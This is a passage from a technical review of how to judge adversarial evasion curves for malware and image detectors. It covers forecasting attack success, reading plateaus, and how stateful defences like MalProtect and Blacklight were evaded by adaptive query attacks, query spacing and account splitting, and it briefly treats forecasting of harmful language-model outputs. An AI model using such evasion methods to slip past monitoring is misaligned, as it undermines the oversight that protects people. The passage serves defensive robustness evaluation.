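1 − F(N) ≈ (1 − F(n)) × (n / N)ᵃ.

They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, language model and judge. Their predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied to each request's observed success rate, was off by an average of 12 percentage points, mainly because it predicts a rate of zero at any budget for a request with no successes in 100 attempts.

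Another common method is to draw a straight line through the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues show why this can go wrong. The points on one curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The early slope may also differ from the later one. If the failure rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k⁰·¹, it falls from 90% at one attempt to 16% at ten, and a line through those two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000. The actual value is 5.1%, because the second term falls slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the total.

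The Beta model has a similar weakness when some cases are impossible, since it assumes that every case succeeds eventually. A Beta curve with a ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ 4.9 matches the three-group mixture at 1 and 10 queries. It predicts 83% at 100 queries and 95% at 1,000, but the mixture reaches only 69% and 80%. Evaluators could add a separate share of impossible cases to the model, but they can't estimate that share from ten queries.

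The Opus 4.5 results show a similar gap. A Beta curve through the rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, compared with the measured 63%. Even if the true single-attempt rate were 5.5%, the prediction would be about 75%. The test may have included scenarios that none of the attacks could break, or the attempts on each scenario may not have been independent.

More attempts per case reduce this problem but don't remove it. After 100 attempts, evaluators can't distinguish a p of 1 in 10,000 from a p of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues can count how many cases had no successes, but they have to assume how p is distributed among those cases. Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts per case, and warn that developers may need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger.

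A power law also can't continue forever on a fixed set of cases. Once only the hardest case is left, the expected failure rate falls exponentially, or stops falling if that case is impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues found an early departure of this kind with Meta's small Llama 3 8B model. The attack succeeded on every request within the tested budget, so no group of very hard cases slowed the decline, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

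Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate along a different axis. They count how many different prompts people send, rather than how many attempts an attacker makes on one case, and ask whether any of those prompts will produce a harmful answer. If prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

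An attacker who wants one dangerous recipe can use whichever prompt works, so their chance of success depends mostly on the largest success probabilities. The tail of an evasion curve depends on the smallest ones, because reaching an evasion rate of 95% requires success on many of the hard cases too.

To forecast the largest probabilities, Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line, so they extend that line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk is remote or likely, but much too coarse for comparing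 two detectors whose evasion rates differ by a few percentage points.

Jones and colleagues point out that a line fitted to ten values can vary considerably between test sets, and that a small set may contain none of the truly dangerous prompts. They also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. These assumptions don't hold if an attacker learns from each refusal, or if a defender changes the model or blocks the account partway through the attack.

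## What a flat stretch can mean

An evasion curve can stop rising before the attack has done all it can. The earlier mixture of easy, hard and impossible programs produced a false ceiling because the hard programs only needed more queries. A curve can also go flat because the attack doesn't work, and the two cases can look identical on a plot.

A plateau is a stretch of the curve where more queries bring no further evasions. It has a height, a budget at which it starts, and a number of active runs, those in which the attack is still submitting new versions of a program. The log of ten programs has a plateau at 70% that starts at 40 queries, with three active runs. This plateau ends at 90 queries, when one of the three programs evades. The next plateau, at 80%, has two active runs and lasts until the cap.

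### How much the active runs can show

Suppose R runs are active and none of them succeeds during the next L queries. If attempts are independent and program i has a chance pᵢ of evading at each query, the probability of such a flat stretch is about

exp(−L (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_R)).

The probability of seeing no new evasions in L queries falls below 5% when the per-query chances of evasion sum to more than 3/L, so evaluators can rule out larger sums with 95% confidence. If the sum is at most 3/L, another L queries would produce at most three more evasions on average.

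Three evasions would be 3% of the remaining programs if 92 runs were active, but 75% if only four were. The limit also applies only to a stretch of the same length, so even with 92 active runs, another 10L queries could bring up to 30 evasions, about a third of the programs that had seemed safe.

A plateau with no active runs gives no evidence about the effect of further queries. If all 92 remaining runs ended at query 60 because no permitted donor feature was left, a curve drawn to 500 would be flat from 60 onwards regardless of the detector. It would give the correct evasion rate for that attack at 500 queries, but it couldn't show what an attacker with more features to try would gain from the other 440 queries, because no run used them.

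### Five causes and their predictions

A curve may be flat because the remaining programs can't evade with the permitted changes, or because the attack is unsuited to the problem or stuck. The attack may still be succeeding, but slowly, or it may have run out of things to try. The defence may also have cut the attacker off, for example by answering "malware" to every query once it detects an attack. The table shows what should happen to the evasion rate in each case if evaluators change one part of the experiment.

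| Cause | Raise the cap | Use another attack | Permit more changes | Change the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion is impossible under the rules | No gain | No gain | Possible gain | Gain only with a weaker detector |
| The attack is unsuited or stuck | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain if the new rules accept what the attack does | Often no gain, even with no defence |
| Success is slow | Gradual gain | Faster gain with a better attack | Usually a gain | Gain with a weaker detector |
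| The defence has cut the attacker off | No gain | Gain if the new attack goes unnoticed | Little or no gain | Gain after a reset |
| The attack has nothing left to try | No gain, because the runs have ended | Gain if it combines features differently | Gain | Gain only with a weaker detector |

Raising the cap can confirm that the attack was succeeding slowly, but if the curve stays flat, all the other causes remain possible. A curve can also be flat for several reasons at once. Of 92 programs still flagged at the cap, some may be impossible to disguise and others may need a thousand queries, so evaluators should check the results for each program as well as the total.

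### Three attacks that stayed at zero

In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such tried three image attacks on NN-AT, the malware detector trained partly on evasion attempts. Boundary Attack starts from an input that already has the wanted label and moves it towards the original. HopSkipJump uses labels to estimate the direction of the decision boundary, and ZOO estimates gradients by making small changes to the input. All three had an evasion rate of 0% at every query cap, while the black-box attack with donor features passed 80% on the same detector.

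The image attacks produce fractional feature values, so the evaluators rounded each value to 0 or 1 and then reversed any change the rules forbid. Suppose Boundary Attack has moved 70% of the way from a benign program back to the malicious one. A feature found only in the benign program is now 0.3, which rounds to 0, and one found only in the malicious program is 0.7, which rounds to 1. Rounding therefore restores the original malware exactly. This becomes more certain as the attack gets closer to its goal of a small change.

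The donor-feature attack avoids the problem because it checks its changes before every submission, so every query uses a vector that the rules allow. The image attacks searched among fractional vectors, and the evaluators corrected the result afterwards, so the detector's responses to invalid inputs guided the search. More queries would have refined those inputs without making them valid.

Rashid and Such conclude that the corrections undid the changes that had carried the samples across the decision boundary. This is very likely, but they don't report how many vectors evaded detection before correction. If many did, the attacks worked and the corrections then reversed the evasion. If none did, the attacks may have failed for another reason as well. ZOO, for instance, normally needs confidence scores, but the detectors in this study return only labels. A small change rarely flips a label,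 so ZOO would usually measure no difference.

An evaluator who had used only the image attacks could have accurately reported that NN-AT resisted three well-known methods at budgets up to 500 queries, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that the detector was robust. An easy way to catch this error would have been to run the same attacks on an undefended malware detector, where the curve would probably have stayed at zero too.

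### Veto voting and the attacker's knowledge

Veto voting also held down an attack's evasion rate, but the rate stayed well above zero. Because one "malware" vote decides the answer, an altered program has to fool every model. Suppose it has a 70% chance of fooling each of five models, independently of the others. It would get past a majority vote 84% of the time but past a veto only 17% of the time. Real models share weaknesses, so the gap would usually be smaller.

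In *MalProtect*, the black-box attack peaked at about 40% or 50% evasion against veto voting, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The gray-box attack, guided by feature frequencies, reached more than 60%. Both attacks faced the same detector, the same rules and the same largest query cap. If the two peaks come from the same collection of programs, the black-box attack failed on at least 10% to 20% of the malware even though permitted changes could disguise it, so the plateau was partly a limit of the attack.

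The size of the gap is a little surprising. The two procedures, as Rashid and Such describe them, differ only in the order of the donor list, which determines just one of the features added in each round. The rest are a random batch. Either that one feature matters a great deal, or the actual program also favours common features when it fills the batch. Evaluators could test this by running the attack with the ordered feature alone and then with the random batch alone.

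Neither result establishes the highest evasion rate an attack could reach. The black-box attack may have been slow, or it may have filled the programs with donor features until there was little left to add. The programs that the gray-box attack failed to disguise may be impossible to disguise, or a better attack may exist for them too. Rashid and Such still describe veto voting as robust to the gray-box attack on SLEIPNIR.

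Veto voting's high false positive rate may also have kept the plateau low. If five models each wrongly flag 2% of benign programs, and their mistakes are independent, veto voting wrongly flags 9.6% of them. In their study of moving target defences, Rashid and Such found that the rate was high at every mix of inputs they tried, from 10% evasion attempts to 90%. *MalProtect* doesn't report a false positive rate for veto voting, because its false positive tests use NN-AT as the underlying detector.

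Evaluators can check how much this matters by adjusting the competing detectors until they all flag the same share of benign programs, then repeating the attack. If veto voting's advantage disappears, its low plateau came from its strictness, which the other detectors could have matched.

### Raising the cap and swapping the attack

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on image classifiers. Two of the attacks were hybrids that combine queries to the target with surrogate models, which stand in for it. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator that produces changes to images, then queries the target to search among the generator's outputs. BASES attacks a weighted group of ten surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs.

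On an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images and BASES on 81.08%. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, both fell below 4%. To rule out too small a budget as the reason, the researchers quadrupled one setting of each attack. They also tried larger pixel changes and, for the largest, doubled the number of queries. The table shows the success rates on the resistant network, with pixel values running from 0 to 255.

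| Setting | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels may change by 4 | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| By 4, with the attack's setting quadrupled | 5.24% | 2.56% |
| By 8 | 9.52% | 5.09% |
| By 16 | 32.67% | 13.76% |
| By 16, with twice the queries | 37.79% | 14.05% |

Quadrupling TREMBA's iterations raised its model calls from about 4,000 to 16,000 per image. The extra calls clearly can't close the gap with the ordinary network, which is what Djilani and colleagues wanted to show. But 5.24% is nearly 1.5 times 3.56%, so the curve was still rising. The researchers also call the effect of doubling the queries negligible. That is fair for BASES, which gained at most 0.3 percentage points on any of the nine resistant networks tested, but TREMBA gained 3.8 to 5.7 points on each.

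In the quadrupled BASES run, the researchers raised the number of steps that the attack takes on its surrogates between queries from 10 to 40, but kept the number of rounds of feedback from the target at 20. The run therefore doesn't show the effect of raising the query cap. Evaluators who increase the budget to test a plateau need to check that the increase includes more queries to the target classifier.

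Other attacks did far better on the same resistant network under the 4-unit limit. Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of images with a budget of only 1,000 queries. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, succeeded on 43.84%. Permitted changes therefore exist for at least 43.84% of the images, and TREMBA's 5.24% is far below the highest rate possible under the limit. White-box attacks are useful here even if no real attacker would have full access, because each success proves that a permitted change exists for that image.

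Changing the surrogates also had a large effect. Against Swin-L, one of the most resistant networks, BASES's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when its surrogates were also resistant. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change cut it from 81.08% to 17.94%. Much of the low plateau on Swin-L came from a poor match between the attack and its target, and the right setting can differ between targets.

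Djilani and colleagues give 79% as Square Attack's success rate on the undefended network, but elsewhere they appear to give it for the defended one, with 16-unit changes and twice the queries. This makes the figure hard to use. If it is for the defended network, the larger changes and extra queries would have overcome most of the defence, but otherwise it is no evidence about the defended network.

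### Planting an input that evades

Switching to another attack works only if the evaluators have a better one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack itself by building a modified classifier for which an evading input certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds it.

For each image, the researchers generate two groups of altered copies. One group stays well inside the permitted distance from the original, and the other lies exactly at the limit. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the groups. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a permitted input that gets a different label from the original. They then run the attack unchanged on the new classifier. The score is the share of images for which the attack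 succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. One of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04, so the attack missed a guaranteed target 96% of the time. A mistake in the code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed it and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the plateau came from the mistake and how much from stopping too early.

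Some defences include a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack that ignores this detector might still pass the first test if the detector rarely reacts to the planted inputs, so a second test requires the attack to find an input that the detector does reject. On a defence by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

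A planted input must be neither too easy nor too hard to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues give a random search about as many tries as the attack has queries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test means little. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the random search did nearly as well, succeeding more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked properly but the evaluators had aimed it at the wrong label, which can't be detected on a modified classifier that makes no errors.

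Failing the test isn't conclusive either, since four improved attacks broke their defences despite scoring below 0.95. A low score means the attack misses things it should find, so its plateau is poor evidence of robustness. A high score rules out only one explanation for the plateau.

Zimmermann and colleagues contrast their test with passive checks by Pintor and colleagues, which monitor a gradient-based attack for signs of trouble such as vanishing gradients. Those checks can help locate a fault, but an attack that only swaps donor features has no gradient to monitor. The planted test can still be used on such an attack because it doesn't depend on how the attack works.

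Evaluators could make one group of malware copies with a few permitted donor features and another with many, then retrain the last layer so that it classifies the second group as benign. They would run the whole attack, including rounding and the check for forbidden changes, with the same query cap as in the main experiment. The three image attacks would probably score close to zero. The test would be less informative for Rashid and Such's black-box attack, which is a random search and so could hardly do better than random search.

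### Cure models

Medical statisticians face the same ambiguity when a survival curve levels off. After some cancer treatments, relapses become rare after a few years, and the remaining patients may be cured or may simply not have relapsed yet. A cure model assumes that a share π of the cases will have the event eventually and that the rest never will. For evasion, the share of programs still flagged after n queries is

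1 − F(n) = (1 − π) + π S₀(n),

where S₀(n) is the share of the programs that can evade but have not done so by query n. The height of the plateau estimates π only if S₀ has fallen almost to zero by the cap. In the three-group mixture, π is 80%. At 30 queries S₀ is still 28%, which is why the curve stands at 58%.

Statisticians call the follow-up sufficient if it lasts long enough for all the cases that will ever have the event to have it. A simple test by Maller and Zhou compares the flat stretch with what came just before it. Take the number of queries between the last evasion and the cap, and look back over a window of the same length that ends at the last evasion. If the window contains k evasions among N programs, the test calculates

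(1 − k/N)ᴺ,

which is close to e⁻ᵏ when N is large. A value below 5% counts as evidence that the follow-up was sufficient, so in a large evaluation the window needs at least three evasions. The reasoning is that a process which had been producing evasions steadily would probably have produced another during an equally long stretch if any were left.

In the log of ten programs, the last evasion came at query 90 and the cap was 100, so the flat stretch is only ten queries long. There was one evasion in the ten queries before it. If evasions had continued at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the last ten queries would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The log is therefore not good evidence that 80% is the ceiling.

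The test can fail badly when programs fall into separate groups. Suppose 115 of 230 programs have a 20% chance of evading at each query, 69 have a chance of 1 in 10,000, and 46 can never evade. All 115 easy programs would typically have evaded by about query 24. The chance that none of the 69 hard ones evades within 100 queries is about 50%. If none does, the look-back window covers all 115 evasions, and the test result looks like overwhelming evidence of sufficient follow-up. Yet by 10,000 queries, about 44 of the hard programs would have evaded, raising the evasion rate from 50% to 69%.

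Several assumptions of cure models carry over to queries. A fixed cap doesn't bias the estimate, because it stops every run at the same point regardless of how promising the run looks. Some programs are also impossible to disguise under a given set of rules. But the "cured" share depends on the combination of program, attack, permitted changes and detector. With veto voting, for example, the gray-box attack got more programs through.

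Sufficient follow-up is harder to establish. An attack that makes a fresh random attempt at every query could always succeed on a later one, so strictly speaking, no query cap is high enough. Evaluators can aim for a weaker standard, such as fewer than 1% of the programs evading between the current cap and ten times that cap. If an attack has a finite list of things to try, a run that exhausts the list needs no further follow-up for that attack.

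The models also depend on earlier results being a guide to later ones. A defence may react to earlier queries, whereas a patient's relapse doesn't depend on how many other patients the doctor has seen. An attack may also change its method halfway through, and evasions could then resume after a long flat stretch. A fitted cure share is therefore most believable for a random attack on a detector that doesn't change.

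### From an observation to the next test

Evaluators should first check the stop reasons in the log, which requires no new queries. They can then rerun the programs that are still flagged, which takes far fewer queries than repeating the whole evaluation.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is flat and no runs are active | The attack ran out of options, the defence blocked it, or the runs crashed | Read the stop reason for each run |
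| The rate is zero at every cap, even on an undefended detector | The attack is unsuited or broken, or the evaluators' corrections undo its changes | Count evasions before and after correction, then plant an evading input |
| Many runs are active, and a few evasions appear at a higher cap | Success is slow | Run the remaining programs to ten times the cap |
| Another attack does better under the same rules | The original attack is unsuited or stuck | Check which programs each attack gets through, and combine the two |
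| Evasions stop after a similar number of queries in most runs | The defence has cut the attacker off | Replay the same submissions with the defence reset or its query history switched off |
| Several attacks level off together, and all of them find planted inputs | The remaining programs may be impossible under the rules | Try a white-box attack, then permit more changes |
| The plateau is low and the detector flags many benign programs | The detector is strict | Compare detectors at equal false positive rates |

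## Defences that react to the queries they receive

An ordinary detector judges each query independently, while a stateful defence compares it with earlier ones. Every altered program the attacker submits to a stateful defence might evade the detector, but it might also expose the attack. The evasion curve can then level off early, even if the programs are easy to disguise and the attacker has many alterations left to try.

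### A race between evasion and detection

In a simple model, each query evades with probability h and triggers detection with probability d, and either event ends the run. The attack reaches query k only if neither has happened in the first k − 1 queries, so the probability that it evades at exactly query k is h(1 − h − d)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for queries 1 to n gives

F(n) = h/(h + d) × (1 − (1 − h − d)ⁿ).

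The table uses h = 0.05 and d = 0.25, and compares the result with the same attack on a detector without memory.

| Queries allowed | With detection | Without detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 99.4% |

The ceiling is h/(h + d), or 16.7%, and the curve almost reaches it by query 10. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of h to d. If both were ten times smaller, the ceiling would be the same, but the curve would take about 100 queries to get close to it.

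Runs in this model last 1/(h + d) queries on average, or 3.3 here, whether they end in evasion or in detection. The defence that detects attacks after an average of 3.3 queries therefore has a 25% chance of detecting the attack at each query, not 30%, because the 30% chance that a run ends at each query includes the 5% chance that the attack succeeds.

Detection matters most for programs that need many queries to evade. In the earlier mixture of easy, hard and impossible programs, with d = 0.05, the easy ones (h = 0.2) would still evade 80% of the time, but the hard ones (h = 0.01) only 17%. The overall ceiling would fall from 80% to 45%.

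Some defences can't react until they have stored several similar queries. If h = 0.05 and the defence can't react during the first 50 queries, 92% of the programs would evade within those queries.

MalProtect, the stateful malware defence by Rashid and Such, makes a new decision for each query. It answers "malware" if it detects an attack, but the attacker can keep submitting queries, whereas in the model detection ends the run. If MalProtect blocked a random quarter of all queries, the chance of evading would fall only from 5% to 3.75% per query, and the evasion rate would still reach 98% by query 100. To hold the rate at 18% after 500 queries, it would have to block about 99.2% of the queries that would otherwise evade.

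### How MalProtect works

MalProtect sits in front of a malware detector and stores the last 10,000 queries from all users together, so an attacker can't escape it by opening more accounts. For each new query, it calculates six scores, which Rashid and Such call threat indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Compared with | Uses the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of features in which the query differs from the most similar stored query | Average difference between training programs | Yes |
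| 2 | Largest number of features shared with a stored query | Average number shared by training programs | Yes |
| 3A | Number of features present | Average for training programs | No |
| 3B | Number of features present | Stored queries | Yes |
| 4A | Autoencoder error | Largest error on a training program | No |
| 4B | Autoencoder error | Stored queries | Yes |

Each score is a relative difference. If training programs differ from one another in 40 features on average, and the new query differs from a stored one in 4, the first score is (40 − 4)/40 = 0.9. Indicators 3B and 4B use the mean of the stored queries plus three standard deviations as their reference point.

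The second indicator is specific to software. An attacker can pad a program with benign features until it looks very different from the previous version, which defeats a simple distance check. But the harmful features have to stay, so the versions still share them.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs inputs similar to its training data well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a program has an odd combination of features.

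A small decision model turns the six scores into a verdict. Rashid and Such built one version with logistic regression and one with a neural network, and trained both on more than 1,000 examples from simulated normal use and simulated attacks. If the verdict is "attack", MalProtect returns "malware" without sending the query to the detector, and the attacker can't distinguish this from an ordinary failure. Otherwise, the query goes to the detector as usual.

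The donor-feature attack probably makes detection easier for MalProtect. Each round adds more benign features to the same program, so a version that already looks abnormal will usually be followed by one that looks even more abnormal. This would help to explain how MalProtect could block nearly all the later queries.

### Results against the query attacks

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect with six underlying detectors. The black-box attack evaded the undefended detectors more than 70% of the time on average. With MalProtect, the evasion rate peaked at about 18% for the black-box attack and 20% for the gray-box one. MalProtect detected black-box attacks after 5 queries on AndroZoo, 7 on SLEIPNIR and 2 on DREBIN. It detected gray-box attacks after about 6, 6 and 2 queries respectively.

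They also adapted three earlier methods to malware. The L₀ defence reports an attack if two queries differ in fewer than ten features. PRADA, originally a defence against model copying, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. Stateful Detection (SD) measures the average distance from a query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the history. The table shows the average evasion rate of the gray-box attack across the underlying detectors.

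| Defence | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62.0% |
| SD | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The last row gives the best result from MalProtect's two versions, which slightly overstates its performance, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The black-box attack also exceeded 60% in most cases against the three earlier defences.

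The way the attack works explains why these defences are weak. Each round can add thousands of features, so successive versions of a program often differ in far more than ten features, and the L₀ defence misses them. SD averages over 50 neighbours, so the first few attack queries barely change the average if the other neighbours are unrelated programs. By the time the history holds 50 versions of one program, many attacks have already succeeded, since Rashid and Such found that 100 or fewer queries were usually enough.

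With detection this early, nearly everything of interest happens in the first 2% of a 500-query plot. On DREBIN, where detection comes after two queries, the attacker can test one altered program if the unaltered program counts as the first query, and two if it doesn't.

### False alarms

To measure false alarms, Rashid and Such sent more than 1,000 queries to each defence. Attacks made up between 10% and 90% of the queries, and the rest were split equally between benign programs and unaltered malware. MalProtect's accuracy stayed above 90%, and its false positive rate stayed close to that of the underlying detector. The L₀ defence did about as well. PRADA had a very high false positive rate on nearly every collection, and SD had one on the two Android collections. PRADA may therefore have held evasion to 19.3% on SLEIPNIR largely by flagging queries too readily.

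Even the test with the fewest attacks had far more than most services would expect. Suppose one query in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a defence catches 90% of those queries but flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 queries, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

The test programs were also all different. A real developer might submit ten builds of the same app in a week, and those builds would share almost all their features. Indicators 1 and 2 would give them high scores, as they would for an attack. Evaluators could measure how often this happens by including successive versions of benign programs in the test.

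### How much of the plateau is robustness

Rashid and Such found that indicator 4A had the most influence on the decision in both versions of MalProtect and on all three collections, while the indicators based on similarity between queries mattered less. But 4A doesn't use the query history, so it would give a program the same score even if the service had never received another query.

Some of MalProtect's protection may therefore come from recognising strange programs, which a stateless defence could also do. Influence on the decision model is only a hint of this, because the other indicators might still catch attacks that 4A misses. Evaluators could test it by clearing the query history before every query and redrawing the curve. If the plateau did not move, memory would not be the reason for it.

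To test MalProtect against an attacker who knows how it works, Rashid and Such modified the gray-box attack. This adaptive attack adds fewer features per round and removes a fixed percentage of the removable ones, so that successive versions look more ordinary and less alike. They ran it only on AndroZoo and DREBIN, because SLEIPNIR doesn't allow removals, and used NN-AT as the only underlying detector. The adaptive attack didn't significantly increase evasion against MalProtect. In some cases, removing more features lowered the evasion rate, probably because the attack was discarding benign features it needed for evasion. Its average evasion rate was 72.9% against L₀, 61.9% against PRADA and 67.7% against SD.

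These averages cover all query caps up to 500, so they can hide a late rise. Suppose an attack evades 10% of the time at every cap up to 300, and the rate then climbs steadily to 40% at 500. The average would be only 16%. A slow attack designed to avoid detection is likely to have this kind of curve, so the rate at the largest cap would be more informative.

The adaptive attack also makes little use of what the attacker is supposed to know, since, as written, it doesn't use the six scores to choose its changes. Its failure is good evidence against that particular method, but weaker evidence about how well an attacker who targets the scores directly would do.

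The history is also finite, so an attacker could space out queries so that each one arrives after the earlier versions have been dropped. Rashid and Such mention this attack but leave it to future work. How long it takes depends on how busy the service is. At a million queries a day, other users would replace all 10,000 stored queries in about 14 minutes, so an attacker who waited that long between submissions could make 100 a day. At 10,000 queries a day, those 100 submissions would take more than three months.

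Rashid and Such give two reasons why the attack may be impractical. The attacker would have to know the window size and still evade the underlying detector. The second reason is not very reassuring, because those detectors on their own let through more than 70% of the programs. A better reason is that waiting wouldn't change the score from indicator 4A.

A longer history would make it harder for attackers to space out their queries, but it would also slow the service down. With 10,000 stored queries, the slowest answers took about 0.4 seconds on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and 0.6 on DREBIN, and the time grew in proportion to the history's length. At a million stored queries, an answer could take 40 to 60 seconds on the same hardware. Storage is a smaller problem. Rashid and Such report 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries, or 8 bytes each, which looks too small to hold the features. Storing a full DREBIN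 vector for each query, at one bit per feature, would still take only 74 MB in total.

### Image defences before and after adaptation

Researchers have tested stateful defences on images for longer, and their results give some idea of how well such plateaus hold up when a second group attacks the defences.

SD began as an image defence. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) keep a separate query history for each account and cancel the account when they detect an attack. They therefore measure the attacker's effort by the number of detections, since the attacker must open a new account after each one. They set the detection threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for NES and Boundary Attack, which both had to reach a specific wrong class using only labels.

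| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, best adaptation | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary, adapted | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |

Chen and colleagues consider this defence effective because even the best adapted attack needs about 97 accounts for one picture. Plotting evasion rate against total queries would make the defence look useless, because the unmodified attacks always succeed eventually.

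Both unmodified attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries. The defence compares each query with 50 earlier ones, so it reacted almost as soon as it could, but every new account still gave the attacker about 50 undetected queries. Fifty queries are very few for these image attacks but quite a lot for the malware attack, which is another reason SD did badly in Rashid and Such's tests.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed this gap by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users and rejecting any that was too similar. The defence detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries, and caught more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary Attack. SD caught fewer than 2%, which fits its rate of one query in 51. When attackers continued after the first detection, they never succeeded against Blacklight, but succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against SD.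 Li and colleagues also designed several adaptive attacks and concluded that Blacklight was highly robust to them.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six existing attacks to stateful defences and tested each on 100 inputs with up to 100,000 queries. PIHA is another defence that rejects similar images, and IIoT-SDA is a defence for malware detectors that keeps a history for each account. The query counts are averages over the adapted attack's successes.

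| Defence | Inputs | Attack | Success before | Success after | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | Square | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | Square | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |
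| IIoT-SDA | Malware | Square | 57% | 100% | 615 |

The unadapted runs ended at the first rejection, while the adapted ones continued, so part of the improvement could come from persistence. Persistence can't be the main reason in the Blacklight rows, because Li and colleagues had already found that persistent attackers failed without adapting.

Square Attack's 29% success rate against PIHA illustrates how an attack must succeed before the defence detects it. Its successes took 3 queries on average, and runs that didn't succeed within the first few queries ended in a rejection. An evaluator who saw only that curve would see a plateau at 29% and no sign that an adapted version of the same search could reach 99%.

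The malware rows use IIoT-SDA, which represents a program's code as an image. The attacks change pixel values within a fixed range, which would usually break a real program. These results show that the detection method can fail, but not that an attacker could produce working malware this way.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold. The share of ordinary images that it rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences, and shows that the limits depend on how many false positives the operator accepts.

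None of these adapted attacks targeted MalProtect. It may be harder to adapt to, because an attacker can tell from a rejection that the defence has reacted, but not from MalProtect's "malware" answer. But Blacklight also held up against its inventors' own adaptive attacks, and within three years another group had raised the success rate against it from zero to more than 90%. MalProtect's plateau under one adaptive attack by its own inventors is similarly early evidence.

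### Total queries, accounts or flagged queries

The defences in these studies impose different costs on the attacker, so they call for different horizontal axes.

| What the defence or service does | Suitable horizontal axis |
|---|---|
| Charges for every query or limits the rate | Total queries |
| Cancels an account after detecting an attack | Accounts used |
| Penalises users who submit malware | Queries answered "malware" |
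| Compares queries with a history that expires | Total queries, with a separate curve for each waiting time |

Changing the axis from queries to accounts can be simple. In the earlier log of ten programs, seven evaded within 50 queries and eight within 100. If each account lasts for 50 queries, the evasion rate is 70% with one account per program and 80% with two. If the defence pools queries from all users, as MalProtect and Blacklight do, the number of accounts makes no difference.

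The number of accounts needed can also fall over time as attacks improve. Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks against SD, adapting them only by splitting the queries between accounts. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels and aims for a particular class, needed 21 accounts on average, compared with 288 for Boundary Attack in the original tests. Square Attack needed just two, but its task is easier because it receives scores and can settle for any wrong class. The two studies also measured some of the image changes differently. Still, a defence that allows 50 free queries per account is much weaker against an attack that needs only 67 queries.

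Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count flagged queries, meaning those that the classifier itself labels as bad. Uploading an innocent picture costs a user almost nothing, but uploading a forbidden one may lead to a suspended account. They write the attacker's cost as

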